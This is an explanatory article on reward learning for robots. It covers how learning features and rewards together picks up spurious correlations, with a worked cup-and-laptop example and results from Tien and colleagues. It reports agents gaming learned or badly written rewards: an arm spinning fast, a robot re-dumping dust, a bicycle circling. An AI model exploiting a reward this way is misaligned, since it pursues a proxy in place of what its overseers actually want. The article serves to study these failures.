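# Spurious state features and brittle rewards when features and reward are learned together

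## What does it mean to learn features and a reward at the same time?

Reward learning is a family of methods for telling a robot, or any other agent, what a person wants from it. The person demonstrates a task or judges attempts at it, and an algorithm fits a function, the reward, that gives high numbers to the behaviour the person approved of. The agent then looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The reward has to depend on some aspects of the world and ignore others. An engineer can choose those aspects in advance, but in many methods since about 2015 the algorithm learns them from the same data it uses to learn how much each one counts. Rewards learned in this way often fit the data well but fail in use.

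*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives a household example. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person wants the arm to keep the cup away from the laptop in case the coffee spills.

### State, features and reward

The *state* $s$ is the full numerical description of the world that the learner receives at one moment. In the experiments of Bobu and colleagues, the state consisted of 27 coordinates for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, plus the orientation of the gripper. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end.

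Nothing in that list of numbers is labelled "too close to the laptop". A *feature* is a function of the state that summarises one such aspect. For the laptop, the researchers used

$$\phi_{\text{laptop}}(s) = \max\{0.3 - d(s),\ 0\},$$

where $d(s)$ is the horizontal distance in metres between gripper and laptop. The feature is zero from 30 centimetres outwards and reaches 0.3 directly above the machine. Height does not enter, so a cup held high over the keyboard still counts as over it. A second feature might measure the tilt of the cup, with zero for upright.

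The whole set of features, written $\phi(s)$, is the *representation*, and the reward is a function of it:

$$r(s) = f(\phi(s)).$$

In the simplest case, $f$ is a weighted sum, $r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$. With a weight of −10 on the laptop feature, a state in which the gripper is 10 centimetres from the laptop has a reward of −2. A feature with a weight of zero does not affect the reward. The reward of a trajectory, $r(\tau)$, is the sum of the rewards of its states.

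The representation $\phi$ determines what the reward can depend on, and $f$ determines how the reward depends on it. If no feature carries information about the laptop, no choice of $f$, however flexible, can express the person's wish. When a neural network computes the reward, its inner layers act as $\phi$ and its last layer acts as $f$. *Joint learning* means fitting both together, from input that the person gave only to teach the reward. The *true reward* is the function that expresses what the person wants. An experimenter knows it in simulation, but the learner is never given it. The *learned reward* is the function the learner ends up with.

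### Demonstrations and comparisons

One way to teach the arm is to guide it through the task by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for the inverse problem. Copying the demonstrated movements directly would be simpler, but a copied path is of little use once the surroundings differ. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the example of highway driving, where the traffic is never the same twice. A reward is supposed to carry over to the new situation because it represents what the driver was trying to achieve.

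The trouble is that demonstrations do not determine a reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, since infinitely many reward functions could explain the same expert. One of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this ambiguity by assuming that people choose trajectories at random, with a bias towards better ones:

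$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(r(\tau'))}.$$

Two trajectories of equal reward are then equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the correction at each step is the average feature totals of the demonstrations minus the totals that the current reward predicts. If the person's paths stay further from the laptop than predicted, the laptop weight becomes more negative. The process stops when the totals agree.

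The other way to teach is by comparison. The person watches two trajectories, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and picks the better. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of such choices:

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau_B))}{\exp(r(\tau_A)) + \exp(r(\tau_B))}.$$

This is the same exponential rule with only two trajectories on offer. Dividing through by the numerator shows that the probability is a logistic function of the difference $r(\tau_B) - r(\tau_A)$. If $\tau_A$ earns −2 and $\tau_B$ earns −1, the model predicts that the person will pick $\tau_B$ about 73 per cent of the time. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person in fact made:

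$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A),$$

summed over all pairs in which the person picked $\tau_B$. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the person picks $\tau_B$ and 1.31 if the person picks $\tau_A$. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory changes nothing.

Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, because a person can judge a pour without being able to steer a robot through one. They also provide less information, since each gives only one yes-or-no answer about an entire trajectory. Neither kind of input includes the person's reasons. For example, someone who bends the arm's path around the laptop doesn't say that the laptop is why.

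### From hand-written features to the raw state

Early methods learned the reward but not the features. Abbeel and Ng assumed that an engineer had already listed the features and that the true reward was a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not trust themselves to specify the weights. Their algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected feature totals $\mu$, with later moments discounted, are close to the expert's totals $\mu_E$. The value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu$, so if two policies' totals differ by at most $\epsilon$, their values also differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every weight vector $w$ of length one or less. The robot therefore does nearly as well as the expert even if the algorithm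 settles on the wrong weights, which Abbeel and Ng acknowledge may happen.

That guarantee holds only if the listed features contain what the true reward depends on, and performance can suffer if the list leaves something out. It also applies only to the setting of the demonstrations, because the feature totals are averages over that setting's starting states and dynamics. Wrong weights that do no harm there can still do harm in a different setting.

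A simple model can predict well when its list of features is good. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh and described every route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, their model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. An engineer can also inspect the 22 weights one by one, for instance by converting the weight on a turn into an equivalent number of seconds of driving.

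Learning only the reward requires someone to list the features first. Bobu and colleagues describe writing a good feature function as slow trial and error, and consider it impossible for most real tasks to name in advance everything that might matter to a person. If the list omits the laptop, the robot will still receive demonstrations that avoid it, and will have to fit them using the other features.

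Neural networks promised to remove this work. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the exponential model of Ziebart and colleagues and put a network in place of the weighted sum. The training signal is the difference between how often the demonstrator visits each state and how often the current reward predicts a visit. Multiplied by the derivative of the reward with respect to the network's parameters, it becomes the correction for every layer:

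$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu]\big)\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ are the demonstrated and predicted visit counts, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters. Apart from a general penalty on large parameters, this signal alone trains both the features and their weights.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their method on small simulated maps. In one test, the reward of a square depended on its distance to objects of two colours. Objects of other colours were distractors, meaning parts of the input that the true reward does not use. A five-layer network received only the objects' positions, not the distances, and learned the spatial features and how to combine them in a single process. It needed more demonstrations than a network given ready-made features, but approached the same performance as the number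 of demonstrations grew. In related tests with ready-made features, the researchers found their method largely robust to distractors, though it overfitted slightly more than an older statistical method as they added more distractors. They attributed this to the network's capacity to fit noise.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied the approach to a physical robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. It learned a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. On one task, pouring almonds from one cup into another, the robot never succeeded with a cost that had no hidden layers. With a neural network cost, the policy trained alongside it succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials, but a new policy optimised against the finished cost succeeded in 34 per cent. On a simpler task, placing a plate in a rack, both procedures reached 100 per cent.

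The drop on the pouring task is an early sign of the trouble with joint learning, though the experiment does not identify its cause. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and they noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is a sensible engineering solution, but it loses much of the purpose of learning a reward. They also tried to learn costs directly from camera pixels and reported that this failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

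When features are learned along with the reward, human effort shifts from writing features to supplying data. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and found throughout that methods working directly on raw observations need large, varied sets of task data to avoid relying on spurious features.

### Causal and spurious features

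Suppose the laptop happened to be at the left end of the table in every demonstration, and the person steered the cup around it on the right. A reward that depends on the distance to the laptop fits these demonstrations, but a reward for being far to the right, which does not involve the laptop, may fit them too. Bobu and colleagues mention other explanations for a single demonstration. The person may have wanted to keep the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths.

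A *causal feature* is one that the true reward depends on, here the distance to the laptop. A *spurious feature*, here the position along the table, correlates with the true reward in the training data, but the true reward does not depend on it. A distractor produces spurious features only if it happens to correlate with the reward. *Causal confusion* occurs when a learned model relies on correlates of the cause instead of the cause itself.

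A learner may use even a relevant part of the state in the wrong form. The laptop's position matters, for example, but the learner may measure how far the cup is to the right of the laptop instead of how far away it is in any direction. The two measures agree on data in which the cup always passes on the right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, stress that such errors vary widely and that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another.

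Machine learning models are usually tested on data held back from training. If the held-back trajectories come from the same table with the laptop on the left, the reward for being far right passes. A reward is *brittle* when it passes such a test but fails once the conditions behind the test no longer hold. This can happen in two ways. First, someone may move the laptop to the right end of the table, so that the reward now favours moving the cup towards it. A test on data in which the old correlation is absent or reversed is a *shifted test*. Second, the laptop may stay where it was, but the robot may reach states outside the demonstrations as it optimises the reward. If further right is always better, the best place for the cup is past the edge of the table, where no demonstration went. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward has low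 test error, but optimising it with reinforcement learning leads to poor behaviour as measured by the true reward.

### Other ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

A person can also write a bad reward by hand. Bobu, Peng and colleagues recall the standard example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for collecting dust from the floor, so its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. When Finn and colleagues tried to write a cost function for the plate-and-rack task themselves, the robot moved fast and aggressively and cracked a plate. These failures happened because the designer left something out, not because of misleading data, so the remedy is to find the omission and rewrite the formula.

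*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to tell apart from a brittle learned reward, because it also involves a correlation in the training situation, but here the reward is correct. In the best-known case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often avoided the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The policy had learned to pursue the end of the level, although the reward had always been for reaching the coin.

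Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward distinguishes the two cases. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns nothing, so further training with the coin in varied places can correct the mistake. With a misidentified reward, the bad behaviour scores well. Tien and colleagues used this comparison to rule out a failure of the reinforcement learning step, since their learned rewards scored the failed policies above policies that did the task properly. Training the cup-carrying arm longer on a reward for being far to the right would only move the cup further over the edge.

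## Why does joint learning pick up spurious features?

Demonstrations and comparisons constrain only the total reward of a trajectory. Joint learning has to recover both the features and their weights from those totals, and many combinations fit equally well. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a robot that learns both at once from input designed to teach the whole reward easily picks up spurious correlations in its representation.

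### How little a comparison pins down

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and large sets of comparisons carry less than their size suggests. Tien and colleagues built their largest training set, of 52,326 comparisons, from every possible pair of 324 trajectories. If the labels contain no errors, all the answers follow from a single ranking of the 324 trajectories, which takes about 2,240 bits to write down, or roughly one bit for every 23 comparisons.

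The unknowns far outnumber the comparisons. In the simulated robot arm of Bobu and colleagues, a trajectory consists of 21 states with 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in all, while the simulated person's preferences depend on four features. Even if the reward were only a weighted sum of the raw numbers, each comparison would constrain just one combination of the 2,037 weights. After 100 comparisons, the weights could change in at least 1,937 independent directions without altering any prediction on the training pairs. A neural network can usually change in even more ways without altering those predictions.

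Some of this freedom is harmless. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the reward the same in every state. Problems arise when different rewards agree on the training trajectories but differ elsewhere, because the training procedure then determines which one is learned.

### Two features that move together

In the cup and laptop example, we can describe each trajectory by two numbers. The causal feature $x$ is the cup's clearance from the laptop, which is all the person cares about. The spurious feature $z$ is how far to the right the cup travels. Because the laptop stood at the left end of the table throughout training, more clearance always came with more distance to the right.

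For each training pair, let $d_x$ and $d_z$ be the values for the preferred trajectory minus the values for the rejected one, and assume that $d_z = 3d_x$ every time. The learned reward is $w_x x + w_z z$, so the difference in score between the two trajectories is

$$s = w_x d_x + w_z d_z.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With step size $\alpha$, the steps are

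$$\Delta w_x = \alpha\,(1-\sigma(s))\,d_x, \qquad \Delta w_z = \alpha\,(1-\sigma(s))\,d_z = 3\,\Delta w_x.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(s)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, and it is the same for both weights. If both weights start at zero, $w_z$ equals $3w_x$ after every step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d_x = 1$, the first step raises $w_x$ to 0.05 and $w_z$ to 0.15.

On the training pairs the score difference is $(w_x + 3w_z)\,d_x$. The loss keeps falling as the total slope $w_x + 3w_z$ grows, but it never reaches zero, so in practice something has to end the growth. Tien and colleagues used two common devices. They stopped training when the loss on validation data had not fallen for ten passes through the training data, and they applied weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Suppose that training stops here at a total slope of 10. Then $w_x = 1$ and $w_z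 = 3$, and for a pair with $d_x = 1$ the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.995 per cent. Plenty of other weights would have done exactly as well:

| $w_x$ | $w_z$ | Score difference in training ($d_x=1$, $d_z=3$) | Score difference with the laptop moved ($d_x=1$, $d_z=-3$) | $w_x^2 + w_z^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 10 | −10 | 11.1 |
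| −2 | 4 | 10 | −14 | 20 |

Only the weights 10 and 0 match what the person wants. Gradient descent arrives at 1 and 3. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any solution with this slope, so a penalty on large weights also favours them. The weights in the last row even penalise clearance, yet they are consistent with every training pair.

Suppose someone moves the laptop to the right end of the table. The better trajectory now has one more unit of clearance and takes the cup three units less far to the right. Its score relative to the other is $1 - 9 = -8$, so the model gives it about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being preferred. Optimisation causes trouble even if the laptop stays put. Raising $z$ alone by one unit increases the reward three times as much as raising $x$ alone by one unit, so an agent that can move right without gaining clearance has a strong incentive to do so. Researchers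 have measured failures of this kind in simulated robots.

The factor of three is not essential. If $d_z = k\,d_x$, gradient descent gives $w_z = k\,w_x$, and $z$ supplies a share $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the score on the training pairs, which is 90 per cent for $k=3$ and half for $k=1$. Rescaling the features to equal spread reduces the spurious share but does not remove it. The weights also depend on the optimiser. Tien and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In this example Adam would raise both weights at the same rate, to 2.5 each, and the pair with the moved laptop would score −5, so it would still be ranked the wrong way round.

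A neural network also learns a feature more readily if it is easy to compute. The cup's position along the table is nearly a single number in the state, whereas its distance from the laptop combines several. Tien and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their hardest task, where the robot has to scratch an itch. They think the model failed to learn the true relation, which involves many variables, because it tends to pick up correlations among a few.

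Real correlations have exceptions, and these contain the missing information. Suppose $d_z = -3d_x$ in one training pair out of a hundred. Ranking every pair correctly now requires $w_x > 3|w_z|$, which rules out the bad solutions in the table. At the start of training, however, the exceptions reduce the gradient on $w_z$ by only 2 per cent, and a reward based on $z$ alone would already rank 99 out of 100 held-out pairs correctly. If people also mislabel about one pair in a hundred, the learner has little basis for distinguishing an informative exception from a labelling mistake.

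This is somewhat less likely with demonstrations. If the arm can move right without gaining clearance, maximum-entropy training with a reward on $z$ will predict such movements, and the mismatch with the demonstrated total of $x$ will correct the weights. But this corrects only for what can happen in the training setting, where no trajectory has a laptop on the right.

### The same tie inside a learned feature

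So far the learner had $x$ and $z$ as ready-made inputs and fitted only their weights. Joint learning also fits the features. The smallest version has one learned feature, $\phi = ax + bz$, and a reward $c\,\phi$ on top of it. On a training pair the gradient steps for the inner weights are

$$\Delta a = \alpha\,(1-\sigma(s))\,c\,d_x, \qquad \Delta b = \alpha\,(1-\sigma(s))\,c\,d_z = 3\,\Delta a.$$

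So $b - 3a$ stays constant throughout training. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all started at exactly zero, they would stay there, so networks start from small random values. As $a$ and $b$ grow, the constant difference $b - 3a$ becomes negligible by comparison, and $\phi$ becomes proportional to $x + 3z$. At a total slope of 10, $a$ is about 0.56, $b$ about 1.69 and $c$ about 1.78 (or the same with all signs reversed). The products $ca$ and $cb$ are 1 and 3, as before.

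The predictions are identical to those of the simpler model, but the error is harder to correct. One advantage of a learned representation is that a robot can keep it when the task or the user changes and learn only a new reward on top. Suppose the robot freezes $\phi$ and fits only $c$ to new comparisons in which the laptop is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The feature differs by $10a$ for a pair with $d_x=1$ and $d_z=3$, and by $-8a$ for a pair with $d_x=1$ and $d_z=-3$. No value of $c$ ranks both pairs correctly. If $x$ and $z$ were still available separately, the new comparisons would have corrected their weights.

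A representation with many features can keep more of $x$, especially if its random starting values are large enough that training barely changes some of them. This may help explain why a random representation can beat one trained on preferences.

### Two stages on the same comparisons

Training the representation first, freezing it, and then fitting the reward does not help if both stages use the same comparisons. The first stage still produces $\phi$ proportional to $x + 3z$, for the reason just given, and the second stage fits $c$.

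Changing the network or the loss does not solve the problem either. Suppose one person cares only about clearance and another cares only about moving right, but they give the same answer for every training pair. A learner that receives only those answers must learn the same reward for both people, however many stages it has, and that reward will be wrong for at least one of them on a pair where their preferences conflict. A learner with a built-in preference for clearance would serve the first person well, but that preference would come from its designer, not from the comparisons.

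Separation can help when the first stage receives information that the comparisons lack. For instance, a person might judge two trajectories with equal clearance to be alike, even though one is further to the right. A representation that gives them the same value must have $b = 0$. The judgement is informative because $d_x = 0$ and $d_z \neq 0$, which breaks the pattern of the training pairs. If every available trajectory still satisfied $z = 3x$, a similarity judgement would not resolve the tie.

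A person can also break the tie without new variation in the data, by naming the laptop. Bobu and colleagues propose a physical equivalent, in which the person teaches that single feature by guiding the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a point far enough away. They argue that a robot that already had the concept of distance from a laptop could quickly infer the person's wish from one demonstration.

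### A causal graph of the problem

The worked example took the correlation between $x$ and $z$ as given. Tien and colleagues draw a causal graph of how preferences arise, which helps to locate its sources. In outline it is

$$x \longrightarrow r(x) \longrightarrow \text{preference} \longleftarrow \eta.$$

The causal features $x$ determine the true reward. Which of two trajectories a person prefers depends on their rewards and on human noise and bias $\eta$, which nobody observes directly. Nuisance features $z$, or distractors, have no causal effect on the reward. The learner receives $x$, $z$ and the preference, and fits a function $\hat r(x, z)$.

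Although $z$ has no effect on the reward, it can correlate with $x$ because the two share a cause. In Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target, the true reward depends on the vector between fingertip and target and on the joint torques. Those make up 5 of the 13 input numbers, and the other 8 encode the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. The torques that move the fingertip also turn the joints, so some correlation is hard to avoid. Tien and colleagues also attribute such correlations to biased data collection, such as never moving the laptop.

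The missing arrow matters once an agent optimises $\hat r$. In held-out trajectories, $z$ still accompanies $x$, but the agent can change $z$ directly. Nothing in the graph makes $x$ change as a result, and if $x$ does not change, the true reward does not change either.

Tien and colleagues add a second graph, in which the true reward also depends on features $u$ that the learner never receives. Suppose the true reward is $x + u$ and $z$ rises and falls with $u$. A reward with some weight on $z$ then predicts preferences better than a reward on $x$ alone, and collecting more comparisons does not change that. Human bias can have a similar effect. If a poor camera angle makes a person consistently misjudge clearance on one side of the table, the learner will fit that misjudgement too.

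The graph does not cover errors in the form of a causal feature, such as measuring how far the cup is to the right of the laptop instead of its distance from the laptop. One such error occurred in the researchers' feeding task, in which a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all training trajectories approached from the front, and the learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

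### Ambiguity that does no harm

A learned reward can differ from the true one in every state and still produce exactly the right behaviour, so a mismatch alone is no evidence of a spurious feature. The classic result is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent's action moves it from state $s$ to state $s'$ with some probability and earns a reward. A designer may add to the reward of each move the amount

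$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting term is the same for every policy, and the final term vanishes if the potential is zero at the end of the task, or in the limit of an endless discounted one.

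Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at a goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so it can gain points endlessly by riding back and forth. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses 4, and the round trip loses 2 points, just as it would without any bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, made this mistake with a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded driving towards the goal but had not punished driving away.

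Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the resulting policy suboptimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse and credit Porteus with a similar result on shaping in 1975.

Shaping describes changes that a designer makes on purpose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned the question round and asked which rewards a learner could never tell apart, even with unlimited data. A reward is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates and no further. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose when all the candidates lead to the same result, for instance the same optimal policy. Their theorems cover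 several kinds of human input:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The choices of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| The choices of an agent that makes costly errors less often | Potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that preserve its average |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of moves that the agent can never reach |
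| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer errors when the difference in reward is larger, so the error rate shows the size of the difference, while error-free answers show only the order. Skalse and colleagues find that the order alone does not determine the best policy when actions have random outcomes. For most of the other kinds of data they considered, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent will act optimally in the same environment.

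These reassuring results don't apply to the robot with the laptop, where the spurious weight survives because the training pairs are few and one-sided. An unlimited supply of comparisons would include every possible fragment, including some in which the cup moves right without gaining clearance, and the weights 1 and 3 would fail on those. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the learner's model of how people choose is correct. Skalse and colleagues point out that neither unlimited data nor a correct model of the person is available in practice.

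Even unlimited data would leave a gap in the table. If the laptop never moves during training, every state with the laptop on the right is unreachable, so its reward is undetermined. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states of two settings differ greatly, the learned reward in the new setting depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some solutions over others.

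### Rewards entangled with the dynamics

A reward may also fail in a new setting because it has absorbed facts about how the old one worked. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to shaping. Suppose that an action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $T(s,a)$, and that the learner fits a reward to states and actions. It may then learn

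$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

In the training environment, this is ordinary shaping and does no harm. But the formula rewards an action according to where it used to lead. If the dynamics change and the action leads somewhere else, its reward stays the same, and the policy that maximizes it may be wrong. An extreme case is a reward equal to the expert's advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available, and so in effect lists the right actions for the old environment.

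Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They proved two theorems for a true reward that depends only on the current state. If the learned reward also depends only on the state and gives the true reward's optimal policy in the training environment, it equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled from all dynamics. Conversely, a reward that is disentangled from all dynamics must depend on the state alone.

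The first theorem requires all states in the training environment to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the proof, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy, they can differ only by a shaping term. Since neither reward depends on the action, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from a given state must have the same potential. Because all states are linked, the potential is the same throughout the environment, so the rewards differ by at most a constant. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method, uses the same definition and argument.

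Fu and colleagues trained a point to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall on the left, then changed the maze so that the way round was on the right. Only their method with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards on states and actions favoured the old path, which was now blocked. In another experiment, they taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant crawled forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied directly from the intact ant. An older method scored −43 even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states does not make up for an algorithm that learns poorly.

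Skalse and colleagues show how much can go wrong without such a restriction. Suppose the reward depends on the state that an action leads to, and an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so both fit the demonstrations equally well. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, the second reward is twice the first. Their theorem shows more generally that, wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign any expected value to an action.

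Restricting the reward to states removes this dependence on the dynamics, but it also means the reward can no longer penalize the robot's own actions. The restriction does not prevent spurious features. The cup's position along the table is a function of the state, so a reward for moving right is still allowed. Fu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learned reward already gives the right policy throughout the training environment, and a few dozen trajectories past a laptop on the left are not enough to establish that.

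## What happens when a robot optimises such a reward?

The worked example of the cup and the laptop implies that an optimiser will push a spurious feature to the most extreme value it can reach. For years the evidence that this happens in practice was anecdotal and came from Atari games, simple navigation tasks and the fine-tuning of language models. Tien and colleagues presented what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem in preference-based reward learning at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023. They gave the learner more comparisons than any one user is likely to provide, all labelled without error, and it still learned rewards that led to bad behaviour in three robot tasks.

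### The experiment

The simplest task was Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. Its true reward at each step is

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where $p$ denotes a position and $a$ the torques at the two joints. The arm loses reward for being far from the target and for using large torques.

The other two tasks come from *Assistive Gym* (2019), an open-source simulator of robots that help people with daily activities such as eating and dressing. In Feeding, a robot arm with seven joints brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, the size of the robot's movements, and how much food ends up in the mouth or on the floor. It also includes a score for the person's preferences, which accounts for food that hits the person and the force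 the robot applies to their body. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm must repeatedly scratch a spot on the person's arm with a tool. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and stays below a limit on force.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it at six noise levels, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. This produced the 324 trajectories, which ranged from skilled to aimless. Pairing them gave the 52,326 comparisons. In each pair, the trajectory with the higher true reward counted as preferred. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 pairs for testing.

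The reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and about 10,000 to 14,000 adjustable parameters, depending on the task. It received 13 numbers per step in Reacher, 40 in Feeding and 42 in Itch Scratching. The researchers added inputs where necessary so that the network had access to everything the true reward depends on. Some of these inputs, such as the vector from mouth to spoon, were already close to useful features. The network still had to learn the rest of the representation, together with the reward, from the comparisons.

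Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on the learned reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
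| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| True reward earned by the policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

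In the instructions published with their code, Tien and colleagues say to run 100 trials of each trained policy. If they did this for Itch Scratching, the 1.3 per cent success rate means four successes in 300 attempts. Feeding had a much higher success rate, but its average true reward was still negative.

### Why the optimiser is not to blame

The policies trained on the true reward show that a million steps are enough to learn these tasks. The last two rows of the table are more direct evidence that the optimiser didn't merely get stuck. Under the learned reward, the bad policy scored higher than the good one in all three tasks, and it also did so when the researchers used two smaller training sets. If the optimiser had only got stuck, the good policy would have scored higher.

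For Reacher, the learned reward is 41.6 higher for the failed behaviour than for the successful one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large implies that a person would almost certainly choose the failed behaviour. Better optimisation would not favour the successful policy, because it scores lower. A better optimiser might find a third policy that scores above 45.0 and also reaches the target, but only by luck.

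The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test trajectories came from the same noisy expert as the training data. If the six noise levels were equally common, about five in six pairs compared trajectories with different amounts of noise. Such pairs can be ranked correctly using almost any sign of competence. The test trajectories also did not include the extreme behaviour that optimisation later produced.

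### Three robots and what they did

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The learned reward correctly ranked reaching the target above folding up without spinning, but it ranked folding up and spinning above both.

Tien and colleagues examined how the learned reward changed with each input and traced the spinning to the joints' angular velocities, which the true reward does not depend on. In the training data, states with high reward tended to have slightly higher velocities, so the network learned a small positive weight on velocity. This weight made little difference at ordinary speeds. If each unit of speed were worth 0.01, for example, a joint moving at a speed of 2 would add 0.02 to the reward per step, but one spinning at 100 would add 1. The learned reward did penalise the torque that drives the spin, but evidently not enough to outweigh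 this gain.

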